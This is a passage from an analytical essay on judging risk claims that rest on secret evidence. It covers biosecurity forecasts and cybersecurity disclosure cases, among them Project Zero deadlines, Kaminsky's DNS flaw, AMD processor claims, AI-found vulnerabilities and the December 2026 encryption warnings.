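Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2 per cent, and the answers were noticeably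 closer together. This suggests that sharing evidence can reduce disagreement about biological risk, though some forecasters may have been following the group rather than the evidence. The trial is becoming dated, since the models it tested are now well over a year old.

### An estimate with its steps shown

Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, estimates the risk of one kind of attack. One to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, release an engineered virus, and the resulting epidemic kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His model multiplies six quantities:

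expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*.

*A* is the number of people with enough education and money to try. *L* is the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory, and *O* is the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles such as detection. *R* is the chance that such a person tries in a given year, *E* is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

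Righetti starts with about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. He assumes that a fifth of the biologists could make an influenza virus, but only 1 per cent of the graduates and an even smaller share of the others. After allowing for practical obstacles, he estimates that about 89,000 people could do it. He thinks hardly any of them would want to, and puts the rate at 0.3 attempts a year per million biologists and 0.03 per million graduates. He estimates that one release in five would cause an epidemic, killing 2.5 million people on average.

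For the AI scenario, he supposes that a controlled trial finds an extra 10 per cent of science graduates able to make the virus, and that AI also helps people write workable plans for an attack. He doubles the rate of attempts among people without biology doctorates. The medians in the table come from a simulation that draws each input from a range, so they do not exactly equal the product of the central values.

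| | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newcomers are not biologists and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try. Readers who disagree can change that input in an online version of the model. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and supplied their own numbers. Their medians were somewhat lower, at 0.1 per cent a year rising to 0.6. Readers can also catch mistakes, such as the summary table labelling *O* as the share of people who would be caught when the main text treats it as the share who succeed.

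Although Righetti shows his steps, his 90 per cent range for the AI scenario is still wide, from 0.15 to 13 per cent a year. His estimates are also not independent of the 2025 survey, because he helped to run it and used its answers as one of his sources.

He also withholds which viruses might cause an epidemic and how an attacker might spread one, because discussing either would be hazardous. Readers therefore have to take the one-in-five chance of an epidemic partly on trust, but they can see which number they are trusting and how much it affects the result. If the true chance were one in ten, the final risk would halve.

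### How much of the disagreement secrecy explains

Righetti's inputs help separate disagreements caused by secrecy from other disagreements. The clearest sign of secrecy is in *O*. When he and his colleagues asked how many science graduates could obtain the DNA for a dangerous virus, the median expert thought at most about 10 per cent could. A large cluster gave far higher figures, and some of them cited private studies in which testers had tried to get past suppliers' checks. People who had not seen those studies could not tell whether they justified the higher figures.

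Secrecy also affects *R*, but here the missing information is about criminal cases, not hazardous biology. Police forces do not have to report every plot they foil. Public records list about eight incidents in the United States this century involving the poison ricin, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, at least thirty times the recorded rate. If attempts to make epidemic viruses were under-reported to the same degree, which nobody has shown, his estimate of the risk would be far too low.

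The dispute over *L*, in contrast, is mostly about things that anyone can study. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to recreate a virus outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could do it with online help. They drew largely on their own laboratory experience. Trials like Active Site's can settle more of this question than releasing a secret document could.

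Experts also disagree widely when their reasoning is public. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions, as did Ron Fouchier and Lynn Klotz on laboratory accidents. International Security criticises many threat assessments for focusing on narrow technical details at the expense of the social factors that shape terrorism. If that criticism is right, the withheld details matter less than either the people who withhold them or the people who object to the withholding suppose.

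The head of biosecurity grants at Effective Giving, a philanthropic organisation, replied to the forum post on secrecy that the field's opacity was due not only to information hazards but also to the time it takes to publish, relationships with possible donors, and public relations. People who have devoted their careers to preventing extinction may also be inclined to think it likely, while Thorstad's series sets out to find exaggerated estimates.

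For near-term attacks, secrecy probably explains a substantial part of the disagreement about practical obstacles and foiled plots, and much less of the disagreement about laboratory skill. For extinction, secrecy probably explains less of the disagreement than the forecasters' choice of starting point does. Estimates between 0.01 and 3 per cent depend heavily on how the forecaster extrapolates from pandemics that humanity survived to one that it would not, and knowing a secret recipe for a pathogen would settle only part of that question. But the XPT's organisers collected no reasons for the extinction forecasts, so this comparison is partly guesswork.

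## Disclosure deadlines and private briefings in cybersecurity

Software makers can repair most flaws, so security researchers usually need to keep the details secret for only a few months. After that, anyone with the skill can check whether the warning was sound. These checks correct mistakes much faster than in biology, but mostly mistakes about whether a particular flaw exists and what an attacker could do with it. Estimates of the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack remain as hard to test as estimates for pandemics.

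### From private report to publication

Project Zero, a team at Google, looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It uses a form of coordinated disclosure with a fixed deadline. The team first sends the software's maker a private report with a technical description of the flaw. At this stage only the maker can check the claim. The maker has good reason to look for errors, because a mistaken report needs no repair, but it may also be tempted to dismiss a real flaw.

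In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it also publishes a short notice within about a week of each report. The notice names the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). Willis mainly wanted to alert companies that build the maker's code into their own products. Outsiders cannot tell from a notice whether the flaw is real, but they learn when they will be able to find out, so a false alarm would embarrass the team within months.

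The maker then has 90 days to release a patch. A patch is good evidence that the flaw was real, because companies rarely patch flaws that don't exist, and skilled outsiders can learn more by comparing the software before and after. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* is to publish the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If the maker patches a flaw on day 47, for example, the details become public on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, unless the maker can finish one within another 14 days. When attackers are already using a flaw, the maker has only seven days to patch it.

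Publication lets other researchers repeat the work, often with code that demonstrates the flaw. If a product's maker calls a report invalid or refuses to fix the flaw, the team that reported it publishes the details and its assessment of the maker's response, so outsiders can judge who is right.

Google Project Zero (2019) defends the 90-day deadline by describing what happened without one. For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let software makers decide when to publish, and many fixes took over six months, while some never came. By July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws under the deadline, and only 95 had become public without a patch.

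Google Project Zero publishes the results in *Reporting Transparency*, a list of its reports. On 3 November 2026, the current list had 44 reports still within their deadline, 57 that makers had fixed and six that were overdue. Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android software and Pixel phones. The median repair took 42 days, but this leaves out slow repairs that were still unfinished. The list gives no date for when the fix first reached a user's device for 46 of the 57 fixed flaws, so outsiders can check whether the maker has produced a fix more easily than whether users are safe.

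Such a list also helps outsiders decide how much to trust the next notice. If 5 per cent of the team's reports were false alarms, there would be only about a one in twenty chance of seeing 57 in a row without a false alarm. Some of the open reports may still turn out to be mistaken, but nobody has a comparable record for warnings about pathogens.

### Kaminsky's domain name flaw

In early 2008, security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates names such as google.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could have used it to intercept email or send people to fake bank websites. The flaw lay in the system's design, so no single company could fix it. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) describes how Kaminsky and Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained software for the system, secretly gathered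 engineers and government officials at Microsoft's headquarters that March. The group agreed to release patches together on 8 July, in a form that would hide what was wrong. Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw at a conference on 6 August and asked other researchers not to speculate before then.

Some researchers doubted there was much to explain. Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security pointed out that specialists already knew about the weakness the patch appeared to fix. Another researcher, Dino Dai Zovi, distrusted an announcement with so much publicity and so little detail, and noted that it was well timed to promote Kaminsky's talk. System administrators complained that the patch did not work properly with some corporate firewalls, so they had to weigh that disruption against a danger they could not assess. Bejtlich (2008), in *Re: Speculation*, wrote that people who advised managers could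 not simply tell them to "trust Dan".

Kaminsky responded by explaining the flaw to Ptacek and Dai Zovi on a conference call, and both changed their minds. Two days after the announcement, Financial Cryptography's *DNS rebinding attack/patch* (2008) quoted Ptacek's retraction: "Dan Was Right. I Was Wrong." His reversal was better evidence for outsiders than another endorsement from someone who had worked on the patch, because he had to admit a public mistake. He and Dai Zovi were not fully independent sources, since both had heard the same explanation from Kaminsky, but they had the expertise to find errors in it.

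The secret lasted about two weeks. Halvar Flake, a German researcher who thought public speculation would help people understand the danger, read some basic reference material and posted a guess about the flaw. A full explanation then appeared on a site run by Ptacek's employer, which quickly removed it, but copies had already spread. Briefing a sceptic privately can win them over, but it also adds someone who can leak the details. Within days of the leak, a security testing project had released working attack code, and attackers soon used the flaw against some of AT&T's servers. When Kaminsky gave his talk, 30 to 40 per cent of the internet's name servers were still unpatched.

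By then everyone could see that the flaw was real, but some thought it didn't deserve the attention. At the same conference, a group of researchers gave Kaminsky a mock award for "most overhyped bug", which Dai Zovi presented.

### The AMD processor claims

In March 2018 CTS Labs, a security firm with six researchers, announced that it had found serious flaws in AMD's processors. It had told AMD only a day earlier, and it withheld the technical details from the public. SecurityWeek reports that the firm was criticized for the short notice and for apparently trying to profit from a fall in AMD's share price. Many people doubted that the flaws existed.

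Before the announcement, CTS paid another firm, Trail of Bits, its usual consulting rates to examine the findings, and gave it technical documents and demonstration code. Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirms that the code worked as described on the hardware the firm tested, but leaves the full impact for AMD to determine. CTS made the check sound broader when it said in AnandTech's *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs* that its reviewers "verified every single claim". A reader who relied on CTS's description would have given the check too much weight.

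Trail of Bits also saw no immediate risk for most users, because an attacker would first need administrator rights on the computer and would then have to do considerable work to build an attack. AMD soon confirmed all the flaws, stressed that they required administrator access, and promised fixes within weeks, according to AnandTech's *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits*. It later told HEXUS that patches for many of them had reached its partners within about 30 days. More researchers also confirmed the flaws, though many in the industry still thought CTS had exaggerated their severity.

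In *Response to the amdflaws publication*, CTS's chief technology officer, Luk-Zilberman, complained that the firm faced a "price of disbelief" for protecting users, and wished it had hired five outside reviewers. Four more reviewers would have made it less likely that a careless or dishonest one had misled everyone. But if CTS had chosen and paid all five and given them the same code, they might have made some of the same errors. They would also have done little to settle the argument about severity unless CTS had asked them to assess severity.

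Luk-Zilberman wanted researchers to tell the public about a flaw and its likely impact on the first day, but withhold the details until the maker had fixed it. He thought it unfair for customers to suffer when a maker missed a deadline. Project Zero's early notices now match part of his proposal, but the team has kept its deadline. Without one, a maker could keep the details secret by leaving the flaw unfixed, and no one could check whether a researcher's warnings were about a real flaw.

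### Flaws that governments keep

Intelligence and law enforcement agencies keep some software flaws secret so that they can break into their targets' computers. Herr and Schneier (2017) warn in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that criminals and hostile states can use the same flaws for as long as users' computers remain unpatched, as the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks had just shown.

In the United States, officials from several agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to keep secret. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, explains that in principle officials tell the maker about a flaw when the public interest in fixing it outweighs the government's interest in using it. The government first acknowledged the process after allegations that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in a widely used encryption library.

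Outsiders can't tell how well the process works. A slide in Herr, Ablon and colleagues' *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, from a 2017 conference panel, puts the share of flaws disclosed at more than 91 per cent. That could mean officials kept about nine flaws out of a hundred or ninety out of a thousand, and the flaws they kept could be the most dangerous. Clary argues that a sound process might disclose very few flaws if other people rarely find the ones the government keeps.

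Officials have the list of flaws but face a similar problem, because they do not know what foreign agencies have found. They have to estimate how often someone else will discover a hidden flaw, and two research teams published very different figures for this rate in 2017.

### How long a flaw stays secret

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, obtained data on 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that a private research group had developed between 2002 and 2016. They found that in a typical year about 5.7 per cent of the flaws behind the exploits became public because someone else had found them.

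In July 2017 Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the yearly rediscovery rate much higher, at 15 to 20 per cent. They had counted how often different people reported the same flaw in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. The blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) checked the 468 Chrome flaws they had counted as rediscovered and found that, in most cases, Google's automated testing system had reported the same crash repeatedly. The blog thought only about 45 were genuine rediscoveries, which would put the rate for Chrome at 1.3 per cent.

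In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier admitted the mistake before the end of July. The team checked the Chrome records by hand, and its estimate for the browser fell from 13.8 to 6.2 per cent, then rose to 10.8 per cent. The estimate stayed well above the blog's figure, partly because the team still counted cases where Google's system and an outside researcher had found the same flaw. The October revision, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), gives an overall rate of 12.7 per cent.

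An analysis from the security company Flashpoint objected that nobody outside can check RAND's data in the same way. The dataset also leaves out 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share, but their absence probably matters little. About 40 per cent of the flaws in the dataset became public over the 14 years. Adding 30 more would lower that figure to about 35 per cent if none of them had become public, or raise it to about 48 per cent if all of them had. Flashpoint's more serious worry is that one group's exploits may be unusual.

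The two teams also measured different things. RAND's group looked for flaws it could use privately for years, and probably favoured those others would miss. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that someone had already reported, in popular software that many people search with similar automated tools. They also stopped counting once a flaw became public, usually when the maker released a patch.

If the chance of rediscovery is *r* every year, the share of flaws still secret after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*.

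| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Still secret after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, October) | 87% | 51% | 26% |
| 15% (July, low end) | 85% | 44% | 20% |
| 20% (July, high end) | 80% | 33% | 11% |

An agency that plans to keep a flaw secret for a year might accept any of these rates. The difference between them matters much more over ten years. At RAND's rate, most of the agency's flaws would still be secret after that time, but at 15 per cent, others would have found four out of five.

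The rate of rediscovery is unlikely to stay constant. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so a flaw that survives its first few months may be safer than the table implies. But RAND's estimate that 56 per cent would still be secret after ten years is probably too high even for its own exploits. Clary reports that their average life expectancy was 6.9 years. At a constant rate, that would imply a yearly chance of discovery of about 13.5 per cent, and only 23 per cent would still be secret after ten years. The 5.7 per cent is a median across one-year periods that varied widely, so a few years with high rates could explain the gap. The two studies' estimates of long-term secrecy may therefore be closer than their headline figures.

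Neither study could detect flaws that foreign agencies had found and kept secret. Such discoveries would make secrecy riskier than either study's rediscovery rate implies, unless foreign agencies look for different flaws, as some specialists believe. Flaws can also be stolen from an agency, a risk that rediscovery rates don't measure. Herr told CyberScoop that if the rate was as high as his team had found, the government should keep fewer flaws or examine its choices more aggressively. But he and Schneier withdrew an attempt to apply their figures to the NSA's collection, because nobody outside the agency knows what kinds of flaws it wants.

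### Flaws found by AI in 2026

Deadlines work only if software makers can repair flaws about as fast as researchers find them. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of flaws that the makers did not know about. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), more than 99 per cent of them had no patch at the time. Anthropic offered the model to selected companies and about 40 other organisations responsible for critical software, along with $100 million in usage credits.

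At the time of the announcement, patches could confirm fewer than one in a hundred of the claimed flaws. Even if outsiders had checked twenty patched flaws chosen at random and found all of them genuine, as many as 14 per cent of the rest could plausibly have been false alarms. Patched flaws are also not a random sample, because makers tend to repair the clearest and most serious ones first. Each later patch confirms one flaw, but the total of "thousands" stays unverified until many more patches have appeared. A hash commitment, which is a published fingerprint of a hidden report, can later prove that the report existed by a certain date, but not that it was correct.

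People disagreed mainly about how much AI's new ability to find flaws mattered. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, who called for urgent international coordination to repair flaws before adversaries exploit them. One commenter on the post said that AI was mostly finding variations on familiar mistakes that companies had never bothered to look for, so the surge in discoveries would soon subside. Another thought that stolen passwords were a bigger problem. Policy Pulse notes a concern that giving the model only to selected organisations might break US competition law. This selective release also affected outside checking, because the organisations best placed to test Anthropic's claims were the ones it had picked.

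Outsiders could soon verify two Linux flaws from the same spring. The Decoder reports that the team Xint Code published a flaw that an AI scan had found in an hour, and that Iranian attackers were using it within days. A week later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed another flaw. He had agreed with the organisations that distribute Linux to keep it secret for five days, but the secrecy ended within hours because other people had found the flaw independently. At a constant rate of 15 per cent a year, the chance of a rediscovery within five days would be about 0.2 per cent. One case cannot establish a new rate, but if many people now search the same code with similar AI tools, the 2017 estimates are probably too low.

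The Decoder also describes AI turning a patch into a working attack in 30 minutes, a task that used to take experienced engineers days. This weakens Project Zero's case for publishing unfixed flaws at the deadline. Project Zero argues that it publishes only a few of them, and that turning one of its reports into a real attack takes substantial work. But AI can do much of that work, and if makers receive thousands of reports at once, many more flaws will reach the deadline unfixed. Longer deadlines would give makers more time, but outsiders would wait longer to check the claims, and attackers might find the flaws first.

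### Where the comparison with biology fails

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a company that can fix the problem. If a scientist threatened to publish the recipe for a dangerous pathogen after 90 days, the threat would fall mainly on the public, because no company could supply a quick fix.

Claims about altered viruses are also harder to check. Trail of Bits could run CTS's code on its own computers to see whether it worked, but nobody can ethically test whether an altered virus spreads between people, so the bird flu teams had to rely on ferrets.

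Publication may also help an attacker more in biology than in cybersecurity. Project Zero reasons that anyone skilled enough to exploit one of its reports could usually find another equally useful flaw. A pathogen capable of causing a pandemic might have no easy substitute. A leak could also do far more lasting damage, because nobody could recall a virus once it had started to spread, whereas administrators could still patch their servers after Kaminsky's secret got out.

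Private briefings transfer to biology better than disclosure deadlines do. The CDC tested the botulinum toxin in private, much as Trail of Bits tested CTS's code. However, the CDC's test required a suitable laboratory, while Kaminsky had needed only a phone call.

Some computer systems are also hard to repair. Hospitals and factories often run old equipment that its makers no longer support, and a weakness in a shared standard may take years to remove from every product that uses it. Secrecy about such a weakness can last much longer than 90 days. This is part of the problem with the undisclosed encryption weaknesses that US officials warned about in December 2026.

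## The encryption warnings of December 2026

Within three days, the public learned of two discoveries that AI had made about encryption. Anthropic published one on 30 November 2026, and outside experts could judge how much it mattered. US officials announced the other on 2 December without naming the encryption methods it affected. Some people took this second discovery for a long-term planning problem, while others feared it would expose online banking within weeks.

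Secrecy does not explain all of this difference. The published discovery was harmless for the time being, which is presumably one reason Anthropic felt able to publish it. The secret one affects encryption that people use today, so it would probably have caused more alarm even if every detail had been public.

### A published attack with an estimated cost

A large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. Nobody has built one, but organisations are already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand one. The US standards agency NIST based two of its main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Finding a secret in such a grid is easy with the key and very hard without it.

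An unreleased Anthropic model found a quantum method that solves certain lattice problems faster than experts had thought possible, at least for very large problems. On 16 November the company showed its results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. The panel gave its verdict on the day of publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits. Older attacks need much less computation and are still far from feasible.

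A lattice of this kind consists of several components of size *n*. The discovery matters because, when the number of components is fixed, the computation needed for the attack grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, much more slowly than experts had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding components, so they do not grow in the way that favours the attack. The panel expected someone to improve the attack soon, but left open whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards in practice. It advised organisations to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography.

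Readers could disagree with the panel about the future, but they had a cost and the mathematics behind it to argue about. There was still some confusion. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) mentions days of speculation about a "bombshell" before the papers came out. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) describes a backlash afterwards from experts who pointed out that useful quantum computers were still years away.

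### What officials and companies confirmed

On 2 December the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies issued a calmer joint statement, and eight technology companies endorsed the advice. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, told Newsweek that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

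At first, outsiders could not be sure whether the warning went beyond the lattice papers. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that it did, saying that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the published work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had heard about the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Unless NCSC staff also checked the mathematics, his confirmation adds little independent evidence.

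In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not make clear whether they had found the same weakness. If they had, other laboratories could probably find it too.

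None of these organisations named an algorithm, and each described the severity differently.

| Statement | Severity | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2 December | "a significant threat", alongside quantum computing | How much of the threat comes from the new discoveries |
| Three US agencies, 2 December | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | An immediate threat to a few targets, or a later threat to many |
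| NCSC, 3 December | "no immediate threat" | How soon it could become one |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | A threat to other targets, such as governments |

The first two statements can both be true, although they seem to conflict. If an attack cost a fortune each time, only the most valuable secrets would be at risk. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted messages to decrypt later, so an attack that becomes practical in five years could expose a message sent today. This is a significant threat to an agency that must keep secrets for decades, but it hardly matters to someone paying a gas bill. Whitehouse likewise did not expect criminals to exploit the discovery and thought the public should not worry about their bank accounts.

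The agencies also gave different advice. The NSA wanted its operators to accelerate immediately, while the NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. They may have judged the severity differently, or the NCSC may have thought its deadline was already early enough.

The companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems sooner. Bringing the work forward by years suggests that they don't consider the weakness trivial. If they expected their encryption to fail within weeks, they would want to move faster, but the new date may simply be the earliest they can manage.

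NIST (2026) added that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the results that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this seems to refer only to the published lattice papers. Someone worried about the secret discovery could have taken it as reassurance about that discovery, which NIST had not addressed.

### What outsiders inferred from the guidance

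Alongside its warning, the NSA published guidance on which algorithms operators should look for in their systems. Its examples included most elliptic-curve methods, which protect much of the web's traffic and most cryptocurrency wallets, but left out two larger curves, P-384 and P-521, and RSA, an older method. The NSA even recommended RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum cryptography.

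Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) the same day. He concluded that the popular 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because the agencies mentioned no progress in building quantum ones. The NSA accepted a widely available hybrid method, which combines old and new encryption, although it had previously advised against such hybrids, and Valsorda took this as a sign of haste.

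The list of algorithms is only slight evidence that anyone had found a weakness. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA had not approved any of the flagged algorithms for national security systems. It might have published much the same list if nobody had found a weakness, so the list alone has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The timing also has another possible explanation, because Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that one of the agency's compliance deadlines was 1 January.

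Other details fit Valsorda's theory better. The guidance allows some older systems to use RSA with 2,048-bit keys, which by the usual estimates are weaker than a 256-bit elliptic curve. Treating the curves more strictly would be odd if the NSA had no new concern about them. But the exception may exist because some old equipment supports nothing better.

As of 7 December, neither the government nor the companies had confirmed Valsorda's inference. Even if he was right about which algorithms had the weakness, he could not tell how bad it was. He guessed from the phrase "immediate and widespread" that the attack might be "barely practical", so that few organisations could afford it.

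The guidance therefore revealed more about where the weakness might be than about how serious it was. Attackers can read the guidance as well as Valsorda can, which makes it an attention hazard. Without the list, though, operators would not have known what to replace first. Officials could also have published a minimum cost for the attack, as CIRG did for the lattice results. This would have let a bank judge whether it probably had weeks or years, but it might also have helped a hostile state decide whether the attack was worth pursuing.

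### Insiders, former insiders and hearsay

After receiving a briefing, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote on X, "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it" (quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai, 2026). He told people to assume that the problem affected RSA as well as elliptic curves, and said he could not yet give all the details. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that he then walked this back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kelley, 2026) quotes a more reassuring comment from him, "We're not doomed".

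Prince's advice about RSA is hard to reconcile with guidance that recommends RSA as a stopgap. He may have learned something in the briefing that the NSA left out, or he may have been thinking of future quantum computers, which threaten both methods. Outsiders could not tell which. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the matter a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Soghoian, who collected these reactions, did not know whether any of them relied on secret information.

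In the blog post *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was at first surprised that the NSA recommended the newer algorithms, because cryptographers have studied them less and AI might find more flaws in them. After reading the guidance, he inferred that elliptic curves had a weakness. He later added that "a reliable source" had told him one of the 256-bit curves "was broken", and that this matched other cryptographers' hunches.

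The match is reassuring only if the source had seen the evidence. If the source had just heard the theory that Valsorda published, Schneier was counting the same inference twice. Schneier said openly that he did not know the details, and his readers knew even less because they did not know who the source was.

Schneier also warned that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can defeat it in practice. Suppose defeating an algorithm should take 2^128 steps, and a discovery reduces this to 2^110. Cryptographers would consider this a serious break, but a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need about 41 million years. If the discovery reduced the number of steps to 2^80, the same computer would need two weeks. Someone who hears only a rumour that an algorithm is "broken" cannot tell which of these cases it describes.

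On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) gave a more specific account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, without naming his sources. He reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That would make the threat more than theoretical, but he did not say how much they would need, so his account is consistent with an attack costing either a thousand dollars or ten billion.

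Meanwhile, others guessed at the missing details. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes online fears that RSA or elliptic curves had completely failed, and that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. But experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) stressed that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. They were right about the public evidence, but this offered limited reassurance because officials had just said they were keeping the relevant evidence secret.

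### The fall in bitcoin

Bitcoin owners had particular reason to worry because they use elliptic curves to prove ownership of their coins. Constantin's *Prince* (2026) reports that bitcoin hit a two-year low on 3 December, and Reuters attributed a "dramatic decline" to the warning. Four wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to safer kinds of address within hours. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that their owners were reacting to the news.

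A price is a poor measure of a hidden threat because a fall can have many explanations, even though the price can combine the judgments of many people, some of whom may know things that others do not. If a currency loses 20 per cent of its value, traders may see a one in five chance that it will become worthless, or they may be certain that it will lose a fifth. They may also doubt the threat entirely and sell because they expect others to panic. The fall in bitcoin shows that people took the warning seriously, but not that they estimated its severity correctly.

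### The case for silence and the case for briefings

The companies restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the work and use it to crack encryption.

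The case for secrecy is stronger here than for an ordinary software flaw, because a weakness in a shared standard takes a long time to remove. Shostack repeats a warning from another specialist, Ryan Hurst, that equipment bought today may still be running in twenty years. A new algorithm also can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded.

Soghoian, a specialist in privacy and cybersecurity, worries that leaving the public to guess could cause a rush to upgrade like the one before the year 2000. Without the years of planning and testing that went into that effort, the upgrades could take important systems down. As he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke, so the experts best placed to correct Prince, Valsorda or an anonymous rumour could not do so. Soghoian wants the government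 to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST to speak for it instead of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

The lattice results offer a partial precedent, since Anthropic showed them to some of CIRG's members two weeks before publication. A similar panel could examine the secret discovery and publish only a judgment of its severity. Officials would need to let its members give bad news as well as good, or outsiders would learn to treat their silence as a warning. Even a careful panel might give attackers a useful hint, and the details could leak, as they did after Kaminsky's briefing.

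### The dispute over limits on research

The NSA is also considering limits on who may look for such weaknesses, according to two anonymous sources cited in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post. AI industry researchers might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA might get a first look at any significant findings, and companies might have to stop customers from using AI to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

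The same sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Soghoian describes this as an NSA-imposed shutdown, while VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. Outsiders are therefore unsure even how much of this research continues.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to decide how companies conduct this work and who sees the results. But in their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave Americans more exposed. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) objects in its headline that there is "no way to maintain a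 monopoly over math".

Schneier expects OpenAI's pause to help for a few months, until freely available models catch up. That might be long enough to protect some of the most sensitive systems, but an executive order from June gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography. For most systems, a few months would make little difference unless the government also brought that deadline forward.

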